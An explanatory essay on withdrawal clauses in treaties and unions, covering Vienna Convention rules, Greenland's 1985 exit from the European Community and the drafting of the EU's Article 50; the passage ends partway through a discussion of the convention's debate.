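# Withdrawal clauses in unions and treaties, from Article 50 to Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

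## What a withdrawal clause is, and the law when a treaty has none

A withdrawal clause is the provision of a treaty that sets out whether a party may leave, on what grounds, how and how fast. It usually appears near the end of the text, among the "final clauses" on ratification and amendment. One well-known example is Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, under which the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020. Another is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which North Korea invoked when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

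People disagree about whether withdrawal clauses are a good idea. The right to leave makes a state less reliable as a partner, but without that right the state may be stuck with a mistake or refuse to join. Anyone drafting a new treaty has to weigh these risks, including those now considering international limits on advanced AI.

### Withdrawal and its neighbours

Withdrawal is one party's lawful departure from a treaty that stays in force for the others. Iceland, for example, withdrew from the international whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002, and the convention remained in force for the other parties in between. Many treaties call this denunciation. If either party withdraws from a two-party treaty, the whole treaty ends.

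Breach means breaking a treaty obligation while the treaty still binds the state. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, and it never gave notice of withdrawal. Political scientists long grouped withdrawal and breach together as "defection". The law professor Laurence Helfer objected in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that withdrawal is public and lawful, while breach is unlawful and often hidden. The remaining parties may not respond to a lawful withdrawal by suspending their own duties, as they sometimes may after a breach, and the treaty's own tribunal cannot condemn a state for having left. A state that does not withdraw properly, for example because it ignores the notice period, remains a party and is in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

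Termination ends a treaty for all its parties, as when the treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002 after its fifty-year term. Suspension only pauses obligations. In 2011 the European Union suspended parts of its cooperation agreement with Syria, but the agreement stayed in force. In an expulsion, the other members make the decision, as when the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. Withdrawal clauses do not cover secession, in which part of a state's territory breaks away to form a new state, as South Sudan did in 2011.

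### The parts of a clause

A withdrawal clause can regulate the reasons for leaving, but most require none, and the typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Many contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Such a clause is usually self-judging, meaning that the departing state must describe the events but it alone decides whether they are grave enough. The 1997 treaty against landmines has no such test and requires only "a full explanation of the reasons".

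The next element is timing, which has two parts. A minimum stay bars a party from giving notice during its first years, and a notice period sets how long it must then wait between giving notice and leaving. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both, so the United States remained a party until November 2020, although President Trump had announced in June 2017 that it would leave. It could have left sooner by quitting the older United Nations climate convention, whose minimum stay had long since run out, because a state that quits that convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too. Some treaties instead allow withdrawal only at fixed intervals or on a single occasion, and some labour conventions automatically stop binding a state once it ratifies their replacement.

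A withdrawal clause normally names who must receive the notice. For a treaty with many parties, this is the depositary, the government or official that keeps the original text and passes messages to the members. The notice period generally starts when the depositary receives the notice, so announcing a withdrawal in a speech or at a press conference has no legal effect.

Residual obligations are the duties and liabilities that bind a state after it has left a treaty. Under the law of the sea convention, a state that leaves still owes the financial and contractual debts it incurred as a member. Investment treaties go much further, commonly protecting existing foreign investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years under a "sunset" or "survival" clause. A government can shorten that period only with its treaty partner's agreement, which is why *Breaking Free* (Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues,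 2024) includes among governments' options a termination that ideally comes with an agreement to neutralize the sunset clause.

Few withdrawal clauses cover revocation, which means taking back a notice before it takes effect, though those of African organizations and development banks tend to allow it. Even fewer cover rejoining. Article 50 is unusual in stating that a former member must apply again like any other candidate.

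The table compares five treaties. The Geneva Conventions protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Energy Charter Treaty covers energy trade and investment.

| | Geneva Conventions (1949) | ABM Treaty (1972) | Energy Charter Treaty (1994) | African Union Constitutive Act (2000) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
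|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Any | Supreme interests in jeopardy, with a statement of the events | Any | Any | Any |
| Minimum stay | None | None | 5 years | None | 3 years |
| Notice period | 1 year, or longer if the state is at war | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Who must be told | Swiss government | The other party | Portugal, as depositary | Head of the Union's Commission | UN Secretary-General |
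| Special residual obligations | General laws of war | None | Existing investments keep protection for 20 years | None | None |
| Revocation | No rule | No rule | No rule | Allowed during the year | No rule |
| Return | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains a party until peace has come and the release and repatriation of protected people is over. The drafters evidently saw that a state most wants to drop the rules on prisoners during a war, when prisoners most need them.

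### How common clauses and departures are

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) took a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found a withdrawal clause in 60 percent. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The notice period was usually six or twelve months.

The 60 percent figure may be too low for multilateral treaties, which matter most here. Most of the sample consists of two-party agreements, and Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, thinks that clauses are more common in multilateral ones, though on anecdotal evidence. An earlier survey by the lawyer Kelvin Widdows, cited in Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), found clauses in nearly 90 percent of treaties of both kinds registered between 1967 and 1971. The two figures are hard to reconcile. But a treaty without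 a clause need not last for ever. Koremenos found that two-thirds of the treaties in a different sample, of 146 treaties, had a limited term.

The best-known figures on actual withdrawals come from Helfer's 2005 article. Using records from the United Nations and other treaty offices, Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. That is roughly one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left some multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Yet only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had ever lost a member this way. Withdrawals therefore seem to cluster in a few treaties that turned out badly for many of their parties. Of the treaties concluded from 1945 to 1949, 14 percent had lost at least one member, a far higher share than among recent ones.

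These counts include many routine withdrawals, such as a foreign ministry clearing out defunct conventions or a state replacing an old treaty with its revised version. They exclude bilateral treaties, treaties with no withdrawal clause, threats to leave, and notices that a state later took back. They also stop in 2004, so they miss the later withdrawals of Bolivia and Ecuador from the convention behind the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites India's termination of investment treaties with 58 countries, but those treaties are bilateral and would be excluded whatever the cutoff date. Even so, Helfer's figures contradict the old belief that states almost never leave treaties.

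Threats to withdraw also matter, because a government may talk about leaving in order to stay on better terms. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a disappointing organization can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the most demanding members leave first. It can also strengthen voice, because people listen more closely to a member who might leave. Treaties show both effects. A state that has left can no longer send delegates or place its nationals on the treaty's monitoring bodies. But in 1965 the United States gave notice that it would quit the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, obtained the changes it wanted, and took the notice back before it took effect. Larger states have more leverage, but they may still not get the changes they want. According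 to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, many regional powers that leave hoping for reform return to an organization that has changed little.

### The law when there is no clause

Where a treaty is silent, lawyers turn to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties. The United Nations lists 119 parties to it. The United States is not among them, and the convention covers only treaties that its parties concluded after it came into force for them, from 1980 at the earliest. For other states and older treaties, its rules apply only so far as they reflect customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. (The convention, incidentally, has no withdrawal clause of its own.)

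Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty either as the treaty itself provides or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. Under Article 56, the presumption is that a state cannot leave a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal. The state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or that a right to withdraw "may be implied by the nature of the treaty", but it must still give at least twelve months' notice.

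The wording of Article 56 is vague because its drafters on the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, could not agree. In 1957 one member, Gerald Fitzmaurice, proposed that treaties without a withdrawal clause should last indefinitely, with exceptions for types such as alliances and trade agreements. Humphrey Waldock, who took over the task, rejected a general presumption and in 1963 drew up two lists. Under his proposal, states could leave trade treaties, alliances, technical cooperation agreements and the founding treaties of international organizations, but not treaties on boundaries, peace or disarmament, or those that set down general international law. The commission split over the lists, and Article 56 is what remained after the drafters removed them. Waldock's decision to include disarmament among the treaties states could not leave looks a little odd now,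 because many arms treaties have express withdrawal clauses.

The leading test case came in 1997, when North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, concluded that no state can withdraw from it. The committee reasoned that the drafters left out a clause deliberately, because the covenant's optional protocol, from the same negotiations, does allow withdrawal. It added that the rights belong to the people living in a country, so a government cannot give them away. The Secretary-General reached the same result by relying on Article 54, under which North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and Denmark, for one, did not. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report to the committee, which suggests it accepted that it was still a party.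 Most commentators now think that states cannot withdraw from human rights treaties that lack a withdrawal clause. The question is much more open for other kinds of treaty, and Helfer doubts that it is even settled whether Article 56 has become customary law.

A state with neither a withdrawal clause nor an implied right to withdraw may look for other grounds, but the convention keeps these narrow. Article 60 covers material breach, which means unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties can terminate it only if they all agree, either for everyone or just between themselves and the offender. One injured party acting alone can only suspend the treaty. It may do so towards the offender if the breach specially affects it, or towards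 everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. Rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties are exempt, so a state may not mistreat prisoners because its enemy has done so.

Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, under even stricter conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. A state may not use this argument to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. Hungary used it to justify ending a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, citing the fall of communism, the project's shrinking economic value and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected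 the argument in 1997.

Articles 65 to 68 set out the procedure. A state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, either side can start non-binding conciliation. Using a treaty's own withdrawal clause is simpler, since the convention then requires only a written instrument from someone with authority to speak for the state. Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. South Africa and the Gambia did so after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court.

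Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, withdrawal frees a state from future performance from the day it takes effect, but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the treaty had already created. The state must keep complying throughout the notice period, and it remains liable afterwards for breaches it committed before withdrawal took effect. Under Article 43, it also remains bound by any duty that exists independently of the treaty, so leaving a convention against torture would not make torture lawful. Helfer sees this as a deterrent, because a government cannot renounce a rule and lawfully break it the next day.

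Some governments have left organizations without regard to these rules. Indonesia walked out of the United Nations in 1965, although the Charter has no withdrawal clause. In the previous decade Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had quit UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural organization, and the Soviet Union and eight allies had quit the World Health Organization. All of them returned within a few years. They went along with the fiction that they had never left and had only stopped taking part, and often they paid some of the missed dues. Some scholars take this as proof that customary law forbids such departures. Helfer concludes instead that denying states a way out may be a poor way to keep them cooperating. Helfer's reading seems stronger on the facts, since the lack of a clause did not stop any of these states from leaving, though the back payments do suggest that no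 one wanted to concede a right to leave. On a proposal from the United States, UNESCO's members later added a withdrawal clause to its constitution, which the United States used in 1984.

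## Leaving without a clause: Greenland in 1985 and the European Community before Lisbon

The European Union had no withdrawal clause until the Lisbon Treaty came into force in December 2009. The Union grew out of three organizations that six states founded in the 1950s: the European Coal and Steel Community, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the European Economic Community (EEC), which the Treaty of Rome created in 1957 to build a common market. Only the coal and steel treaty had an end date, and none of the three treaties had a rule on leaving. The founders may have feared that a withdrawal clause would cast doubt on their commitment or make departures more likely. Including one would also have meant working out the consequences of a departure in advance, as Athanassiou (2009) notes in *Withdrawal and Expulsion from the EU and EMU*.

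Few lawyers doubted that a member could leave if all the others agreed. They disagreed about whether it could leave without that agreement.

### Could a member leave alone?

The case against a right to withdraw began with Article 240 of the Treaty of Rome, which said the treaty was "concluded for an unlimited period". The law professor Joseph Weiler read this as a ban on withdrawal. In *Alternatives to Withdrawal from an International Organization*, Weiler (1986) argued that a treaty with no end date already lasts indefinitely, so the words would be redundant unless they meant that members could not leave. The phrase is weak support for a ban, because a treaty can combine unlimited duration with an express right to withdraw. The founding treaty of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States does so, as Weiler acknowledged in the longer 1985 version of the article, and the European Union's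 own treaty now does too. The drafters of the Treaty of Rome also chose a milder expression than "indissoluble", the word used in an abandoned 1953 plan for a European Political Community. Weiler gave this little weight because the governments had never published the drafting records.

The case law of the European Court of Justice, which interprets the treaties, was a firmer basis for arguing that members could not leave unilaterally. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the court held that the members had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights". In 1971, in a dispute with France over Euratom, it added that members could not take back powers they had given the Community unless the treaty expressly allowed it. Neither case concerned withdrawal, but a unilateral exit would be hard to reconcile with either ruling.

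Opponents of a right to leave also cited the preamble, in which the members had committed themselves to "an ever closer union". They pointed out that a departure changes the treaty, and that any change required every member's consent. Athanassiou, a lawyer at the European Central Bank, added that an aggrieved member had other remedies. It could sue the Community's institutions or another member, and in a war or a breakdown of public order it could take temporary emergency measures.

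Supporters of a right to leave relied on state sovereignty and on the Vienna Convention's rules on implied rights of withdrawal and changed circumstances. Most commentators thought these rules gave a member little help. The Community, with its permanent institutions and its own body of law, had little in common with a military alliance, the classic example of a treaty that a state may leave on reasonable notice. The German jurist Karl Doehring defended a narrower right, which applied only if the Community's institutions, including its court, had exceeded their powers and the member had no other option.

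Britain's 1975 referendum seemed to offer a precedent. Britain had joined in 1973. According to the House of Commons Library's *The 1974-75 UK Renegotiation of EEC Membership and Referendum* (2015), Labour promised in both 1974 elections to renegotiate the terms and then let the public decide whether to stay. About 67 percent voted to stay. No other member had argued that Britain was not free to leave, and Athanassiou observes that holding the vote presupposed a right to leave.

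The referendum is a weak legal precedent, however. Britain never gave notice, so the other governments had nothing to contest, and they may have assumed that a vote to leave would lead to negotiations. Before Britain joined, its own Attorney General had also told Parliament in May 1971 that it would remain free in domestic law to undo the decision to join, but that doing so unilaterally would not "in any foreseeable circumstances" be consistent with Britain's international obligations (Hansard, 1971).

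The German Constitutional Court gave much stronger support to the idea of a unilateral right to withdraw in October 1993, when it ruled on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. The court let Germany ratify the treaty, reasoning that the member states were still the "Masters of the Treaties" and that a state could ultimately revoke its accession by its own act. The ruling carried political weight because it came from the highest court of the largest member. But a national court could not settle what the treaties meant for the other members. The Court of Justice had that authority, and it had leaned against a unilateral right.

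The disagreement continued after the Lisbon Treaty added a withdrawal clause. According to Dixon's *Article 50 and Member State Sovereignty* (2019), the Czech and Latvian constitutional courts saw the clause as a balanced process for exercising a sovereign right to withdraw, which suggests that the right already existed. Athanassiou inferred the opposite, arguing that the clause would have been redundant if members had already had the right. That does not quite follow, because a clause can add a procedure and a deadline to an existing right.

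Athanassiou concluded that before Lisbon a member could lawfully leave only by agreement with all the others, which meant amending the treaties. A unilateral exit would have been highly controversial in law, except perhaps as a last resort after a very serious and lasting breach by others or in an extreme national emergency. The United States Supreme Court took a similar position after the Civil War in *Texas v. White*, holding that a state could not secede alone but might do so with the consent of the other states. Athanassiou's conclusion seems right on the law at the time, but the law might not have stopped a determined government, since the Community had no means of forcing a member to stay.

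### Staying in without complying

Weiler, too, thought the legal question had little practical importance. If a member decided to leave, the others would react with "regret or relief" but would not go to court to stop it. It would be in the departing state's interest to negotiate, because its companies and citizens depended on Community law and an abrupt exit would leave their legal position uncertain. Weiler was more concerned about members that stayed and avoided their obligations.

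A member state could stop taking part without leaving the Community. In 1965 France withdrew its ministers from Community meetings, in what became known as the "empty chair" crisis. It remained bound by the treaty throughout and returned in 1966, after a compromise that in practice gave each government a veto wherever it claimed a vital national interest.

A government could also block a common policy and then act alone on the ground that none existed. Britain tried this in 1979, when it helped block a decision on fish conservation measures and then introduced its own. The Court of Justice ruled in 1981 that the power to protect fish stocks had passed permanently to the Community. Britain could act in the meantime, but only after seeking the approval of the European Commission, the Community's executive.

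The crudest method was to ignore unwelcome rules. This was harder in the EEC than in most international organizations, because individuals could invoke Community law in national courts, and a democratic government cannot easily defy its own judges.

Weiler believed that these obstacles made evasion unrewarding, though France had got much of what it wanted. More surprisingly, given its reading of Article 240, the article concluded that it was better to let a state that could not accept its EEC obligations leave, "even unilaterally". Weiler argued this on policy grounds and did not change his legal analysis. He reasoned that a worldwide organization may do well to keep members that break some of its rules, because wide membership is valuable in itself, but that the EEC could not function that way.

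### How Greenland left

Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953, when it became an integral part of Denmark with two seats in the Danish parliament. In October 1972 Denmark held a referendum on joining the Community. In the country as a whole 63 percent voted in favour, but in Greenland 70 percent voted against, according to Rebhan's *Euroscepticism in Greenland in the 1970s and 1980s*. The Faroe Islands, which also belong to the Danish kingdom, already had home rule and stayed out. Greenland did not have home rule, so it entered with the rest of Denmark on 1 January 1973.

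Fishing, which employed a quarter of the workforce, dominated the debate that followed. Community rules reserved only the first 12 miles of sea for local boats, while Iceland, outside the Community, controlled 200. Many West German trawlers fished off Greenland, some illegally. Yet Rebhan finds that the main motive was self-government, and that Greenlanders wanted control of their fish more for political than economic reasons. Greenland's prime minister, Jonathan Motzfeldt, told the island's parliament in 1981 that membership paid economically but did not work politically. That year Greenland received 445 European currency units (ECU) per head in structural aid, compared with an average of 54 in the Community's priority regions.

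Greenland's withdrawal from the Community began with home rule, which 70 percent of Greenlanders approved in January 1979 and which took effect on 1 May. In the April elections, a party opposed to Community membership won a majority. The Danish government had told the other members in 1975 that it would not stand in the way if Greenlanders wanted a different relationship. Greenland held its own referendum on membership on 23 February 1982, in which 52 percent voted to leave and 46.1 percent to stay.

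The vote was only consultative, and Denmark still ran Greenland's foreign policy, so the formal request had to come from Copenhagen. On 19 May 1982 the Danish government proposed amending all three founding treaties. Its draft centred on one sentence for each treaty: "This Treaty shall not apply to Greenland." Every member state had to agree to and ratify the amendments, so any one of them could have blocked the withdrawal.

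In its opinion of February 1983, *Status of Greenland*, the European Commission regretted the request but supported it, and recommended making Greenland an "overseas country or territory". This status gives a territory favourable access to the common market without belonging to the Community, and the founders had devised it for the members' colonies. The Commission also saw a political advantage in it, since only non-European territories qualify and no region of Europe could cite Greenland to ask for the same.

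Members of the European Parliament had similar worries. In March 1983 the Parliament's Political Affairs Committee called the withdrawal of part of a member state a dangerous precedent that might weaken member states' commitment to further integration, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European history. But the committee did not oppose Greenland's new status, and in May the Legal Affairs Committee assented to it with regret.

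The negotiations took almost another year and were mostly about fish. Under the final deal, Greenland could sell its fish duty-free in the Community as long as Community boats had satisfactory access to its waters. A ten-year fisheries agreement, renewable for six years at a time, set out the details. A British minister told Parliament that the Community would pay Greenland 26.5 million ECU (about £15 million) a year, up from 18.5 million ECU in an earlier draft (Hansard, 1984).

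All ten members signed the treaty on 13 March 1984. Greenland had hoped to leave on 1 January 1985, but West Germany and Ireland did not ratify until 24 January, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Treaty amending, with regard to Greenland, the Treaties establishing the European Communities* (1984). The treaty therefore took effect on 1 February, almost three years after the referendum.

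British politicians disagreed about who had got the better deal. George Foulkes, speaking for the Labour opposition, congratulated the Greenlanders on winning £300 per person. The Conservative Teddy Taylor objected that they were giving up fish worth about 60 million ECU a year. Later evidence favours Foulkes. The European Commission's *Mid Term Review of the Fourth Fisheries Protocol* (2002) estimated that the fish had been worth far less than the payment from the beginning, partly because almost no cod was left by 1985. Under the agreement then in force, the Community was paying €42.8 million a year for fishing rights worth about €28 million, and its boats were leaving much of the quota uncaught. The Commission acknowledged that Greenland had continued to receive the same amount as it had in aid before leaving. The Community also benefited by using part of its Greenland quotas to balance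 fishing deals with Norway, Iceland and the Faroes.

In 2002 the Commission proposed replacing this arrangement with a broader partnership, and since 2007 the Union has paid for fishing rights and development aid separately. In 2024 it opened an office in Nuuk, Greenland's capital. Prospect's *Greenland* (2025) reports that there has never been serious demand to rejoin, but suggests the Union may now be more popular there than the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, has spoken of annexing the island. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed an American takeover, then dropped the threat. Greenland remains an overseas territory associated with the Union.

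### What the case proves

Greenland was never a member state, although its departure is sometimes called the first Brexit. Denmark was the member, and because it stayed, Greenland had an advocate with a vote in the Council, the body of national ministers that had to approve the terms. A departing member state would have had to negotiate without such an advocate. Greenland's exit still took three years, even though it had only about 50,000 people and an economy built largely on one industry.

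The exit was also not unilateral, since Greenland left by a treaty amendment that all ten members ratified. The case would have tested the disputed point only if a member had refused to ratify. West Germany, whose fleet had the most to lose, might have refused, but the fisheries agreement protected its quotas. The outcome fits Weiler's prediction that the members would negotiate an exit instead of fighting it in court, but it is not independent confirmation, because Weiler already knew of the Greenland settlement and used it as an illustration.

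Algeria had left the Community earlier, with far fewer formalities. Parts of the Treaty of Rome had applied to Algeria because France governed it as French territory. When Algeria became independent in 1962, it left without any treaty amendment, and its name stayed in the treaty until the Maastricht revision thirty years later. In 1983 the Commission denied that this was a precedent for Greenland, because the circumstances were completely different and Algeria had received no new status. Neither case involved a member state withdrawing, since Algeria had broken away from France and Greenland remained part of Denmark.

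British politicians noticed the lack of a withdrawal clause at the time. In the Commons debate of July 1984, Foulkes warned against treating Greenland as a precedent for a whole member state, but conceded that a small self-governing part of one might try to use it that way. Taylor thought the complicated arrangements showed that the treaties held members as if "in a prison from which there is no way out", and asked for a clear procedure for leaving. The minister, Ray Whitney, replied that "no member state has any intention of leaving the Community" and that drafting a procedure would waste time and negotiating power.

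## Why the European Union wrote Article 50

Eighteen years after Whitney dismissed the idea, a convention on the Union's future began drafting the withdrawal procedure that Taylor had asked for. The governments had set up the convention to consider a constitution, partly because ten countries, eight of them formerly communist, were about to join. Its 105 members came from governments, national parliaments and the Union's institutions, and the candidate countries also took part. The former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing chaired it, and the former prime ministers Giuliano Amato of Italy and Jean-Luc Dehaene of Belgium were vice-chairmen. A small steering group, the Praesidium, wrote the drafts. The convention was supposed to decide by consensus, but Giscard declined to define the term.

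An exit right was unusual in such a document. Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, counts only two other federal systems with one: Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Ethiopia, where members probably could not use it in practice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned that exit rights encourage blackmail, and the economists Massimo Bordignon and Sandro Brusco had argued that leaving them out makes a federation more stable.

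The delegates had to decide whether member states should have a right to leave and who should control the terms of departure. Many wanted a right to leave, with the Union setting the terms.

### The proposals of 2002

In September 2002 Andrew Duff, a British Liberal Democrat in the European Parliament and a committed federalist, made the first proposal, a model constitution that let states leave on terms agreed with the Union. *A Very European Way Out* (Ganderson, Donati and colleagues, 2024) traces the clause from that proposal. Duff thought that if reluctant members left, the others could integrate further, but warned that a unilateral exit would bring "maximum disruption for everyone concerned". Alain Lamassoure, a French centre-right member of the same parliament, proposed a right to leave under "strict and deterrent conditions". He hoped this right would answer critics who called the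 Union a superstate.

In October Peter Hain, the British government's representative, submitted a draft constitution written by a group of lawyers led by Alan Dashwood of Cambridge. It stated that a member "does not need 'permission' to withdraw". Robert Badinter, a French Socialist and constitutional lawyer, wanted the European Court of Justice to arbitrate in any withdrawal. All four proposals included a right to leave, but only Hain's gave the departing state control.

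Giscard told *Der Spiegel* that month that a state would "probably" be able to leave, according to Agence Europe's *VGE predicts "probable" exit route* (2002). On 28 October he presented an outline constitution, the European Convention's *Avant projet* (2002). Article 46 was a placeholder for a voluntary withdrawal procedure, and a note at the top of the outline cautioned that including an article did not prejudge the debate.

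Two less generous proposals followed in December. The European Commission's draft, known as Penelope, allowed withdrawal only when the constitution was being revised, and only after two years. The Commission reasoned that a state opposed to a revision could then leave instead of blocking it. Elmar Brok, a German Christian Democrat, wanted no withdrawal clause because he thought it would undermine the members' duty of solidarity. He argued that if there had to be one, the convention should also consider letting members expel a state.

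### The draft article and the debate

The Praesidium published a full Article 46 on 2 April 2003. Under it, any member could decide to leave according to its own constitutional rules and would then notify the Council. The Union would negotiate an agreement with that state on the arrangements for leaving. The Council would approve the agreement by qualified majority, a weighted vote that requires much more than half but not unanimity, with the European Parliament's assent. The departing state would take no part in the Council's discussions about its withdrawal. If the two sides reached no agreement, membership would end two years after the notice.

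The last rule mattered most, because it meant that the other members could delay a departure but not prevent it. In the European Convention's *Titre X : L'appartenance à l'Union* (2003), the Praesidium explained that an agreement was desirable but should not be a condition of leaving, since that would deprive voluntary withdrawal of its substance. It admitted that the legal consequences of leaving without an agreement still had to be worked out.

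The plenary debated the draft on 25 April. According to Agence Europe's *Divergence over clause on pulling out of Union and arrangements for ratification* (2003), a large majority wanted a withdrawal clause, but most speakers wanted it to carry strict conditions. Pascale Andreani, for the French government, said states must not be able to leave "for just any reason". The French senator Hubert Haenel did not want the Union to become like Piccadilly Circus, with people coming and going as they pleased. António Vitorino, a European commissioner, would have allowed withdrawal only in exceptional circumstances, during a treaty revision and with a unanimous vote in the Council.

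Some delegates wanted to delete the article. Gijs de Vries, representing the Dutch government, said it would turn a political union into something like the International Postal Union, which states can leave at any time. The German parliamentarian Jürgen Meyer thought members could leave anyway, and saw no reason to offer Eurosceptics an exit "on a silver platter". He expected them to call to leave whenever the EU proposed something difficult.

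Delegates from the candidate countries often replied by citing their own history. Liene Liepina, a Latvian parliamentarian, said people at home were asking, "Do we really want to go from one Union to another?" Henrik Hololei, representing the Estonian government, said the constitution would be very hard to defend in Estonia without the article.

The Praesidium changed little in its draft. It did not adopt the proposal to allow withdrawal only when the treaties were revised, although 20 delegates, including those of the French and Belgian governments, had signed amendments to that effect. It also did not adopt Lamassoure's idea of barring a former member from returning for 20 years. Two Eurosceptics, the British Conservative David Heathcoat-Amory and the Danish member of the European Parliament Jens-Peter Bonde, failed to get the departing state admitted to the other members' talks or the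 two-year period cut to one. The final draft of July 2003 allowed the two years to be extended, which the Praesidium hoped would encourage an agreement, and required a former member to reapply in the normal way.

National governments adopted the constitution in June 2004, with a slightly revised exit clause. The clause stated expressly that an extension needed a unanimous decision of the European Council, the body of heads of state or government. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, for reasons unrelated to the clause. Two years later, the governments moved many of the constitution's reforms into the Lisbon Treaty. John Kerr, the British diplomat who had been the convention's secretary-general, pressed them to keep the exit clause, and they did. It became Article 50 and attracted almost no attention during ratification.

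### Exit as a substitute for a veto

Huysmans, an economist, attributes the clause to the 2004 enlargement. A country that joins a union accepts its present policies, but the other members may change them later. If the newcomer differs a lot from the rest, they may keep outvoting it. It will therefore want protection before it joins, either a veto or a right to leave.

Whether a member has a veto depends on the voting rule. Take a union in which A has 50 percent of the votes, B has 30 and C has 20. If a decision needs more than 80 percent, all three must agree, so each has a veto. If it needs more than 70 but no more than 80 percent, A and B can decide without C. If it needs more than 50 but no more than 70 percent, A needs only one partner, and neither B nor C can block a decision alone.

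Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and C, a poor farming country, gains 10 a year from membership. A and B then propose a cut in farm subsidies that would cost C 4. C would block the cut if it had a veto. With only a right to leave, it would object but stay, because membership would still be worth 6. Leaving aside the cost of departure, C could credibly threaten to leave only if the cut cost it more than 10. An exit right thus protects C against the worst outcomes and leaves A and B much freer than a veto would. Huysmans therefore expects established members to offer newcomers an exit right instead of a veto.

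The timing fits this explanation. From 1986, successive treaties replaced unanimity with majority voting in more and more areas. The countries that joined in 2004 were the first that both entered under these rules and differed sharply from the existing members. Their average output per person was €8,571 in 2003, against €29,124 in the existing Union. A qualified majority would require 88 of 124 votes. The ten newcomers would together have 37, just enough to block a decision, but the eight eastern countries among them would have only 33.

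Huysmans tested the argument on the convention's records, coding 75 amendments and speeches as for or against a "free" exit right. Delegates who wanted to attach conditions, such as a compulsory agreement, counted as against, as did those who wanted to delete the article. Of the 94 delegates who took a position, 31 were in favour and 63 against.

To identify the outliers, Huysmans ranked the 25 current and future members by output per person and counted 88 votes inwards from each end. The count from the poorer end stopped at Portugal, and the count from the richer end stopped at Belgium. A majority could therefore outvote countries poorer than Portugal or richer than Belgium on questions that divide rich from poor. Huysmans then estimated how likely a delegate was to support free exit, controlling for factors such as the country's population and the party's attitude to Europe. Delegates from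 the poorer countries were 54 percentage points more likely to support it than delegates from the middle group, and those from the richer countries were 46 points more likely.

The pattern looks less clear in the data on individual delegates. Seven of the 17 delegates from the poorer countries supported free exit, as did 7 of the 38 from the middle group and 17 of the 39 from the richer countries. But those 17 included all 11 British and Danish delegates in the sample. In the other six rich countries, 6 of the 28 delegates supported free exit, hardly a larger share than in the middle group. None of the 13 Dutch, Swedish and Luxembourg delegates supported it. Long-standing British and Danish doubts about integration seem a better explanation than wealth.

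Four of the seven supporters from poorer countries were from the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had annexed. Their position may have had more to do with that experience than with farm subsidies. Half of the eligible delegates took no recorded position, which also weakens the evidence. If Huysmans assumes that they were content with the draft, the effect for poorer countries falls to 32 points and the effect for richer ones is no longer statistically significant.

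I also doubt that the candidates made an exit right a condition of joining, as Huysmans suggests.

The ten countries joined in May 2004, more than five years before the clause came into force, and they stayed after the constitution containing it failed. At most they relied on the promise of a clause, which may still have helped their governments win the accession referendums of 2003. Saint Kitts and Nevis fits the theory better. Nevis, the smaller island, expected to be a permanent minority and obtained a right to secede before the two islands became independent together in 1983. Nevis holds three of the eleven seats in the federal parliament, and the federation has survived.

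### A safety valve under the Union's control

Huysmans's coding merges the two questions the delegates faced, which hides some of their views. Huysmans classifies Marta Fogler of the Polish parliament as an opponent of free exit, although Agence Europe reported that Fogler stressed the clause's importance for candidate countries, and classifies Duff as a supporter, although Duff had proposed that states leave on agreed terms.

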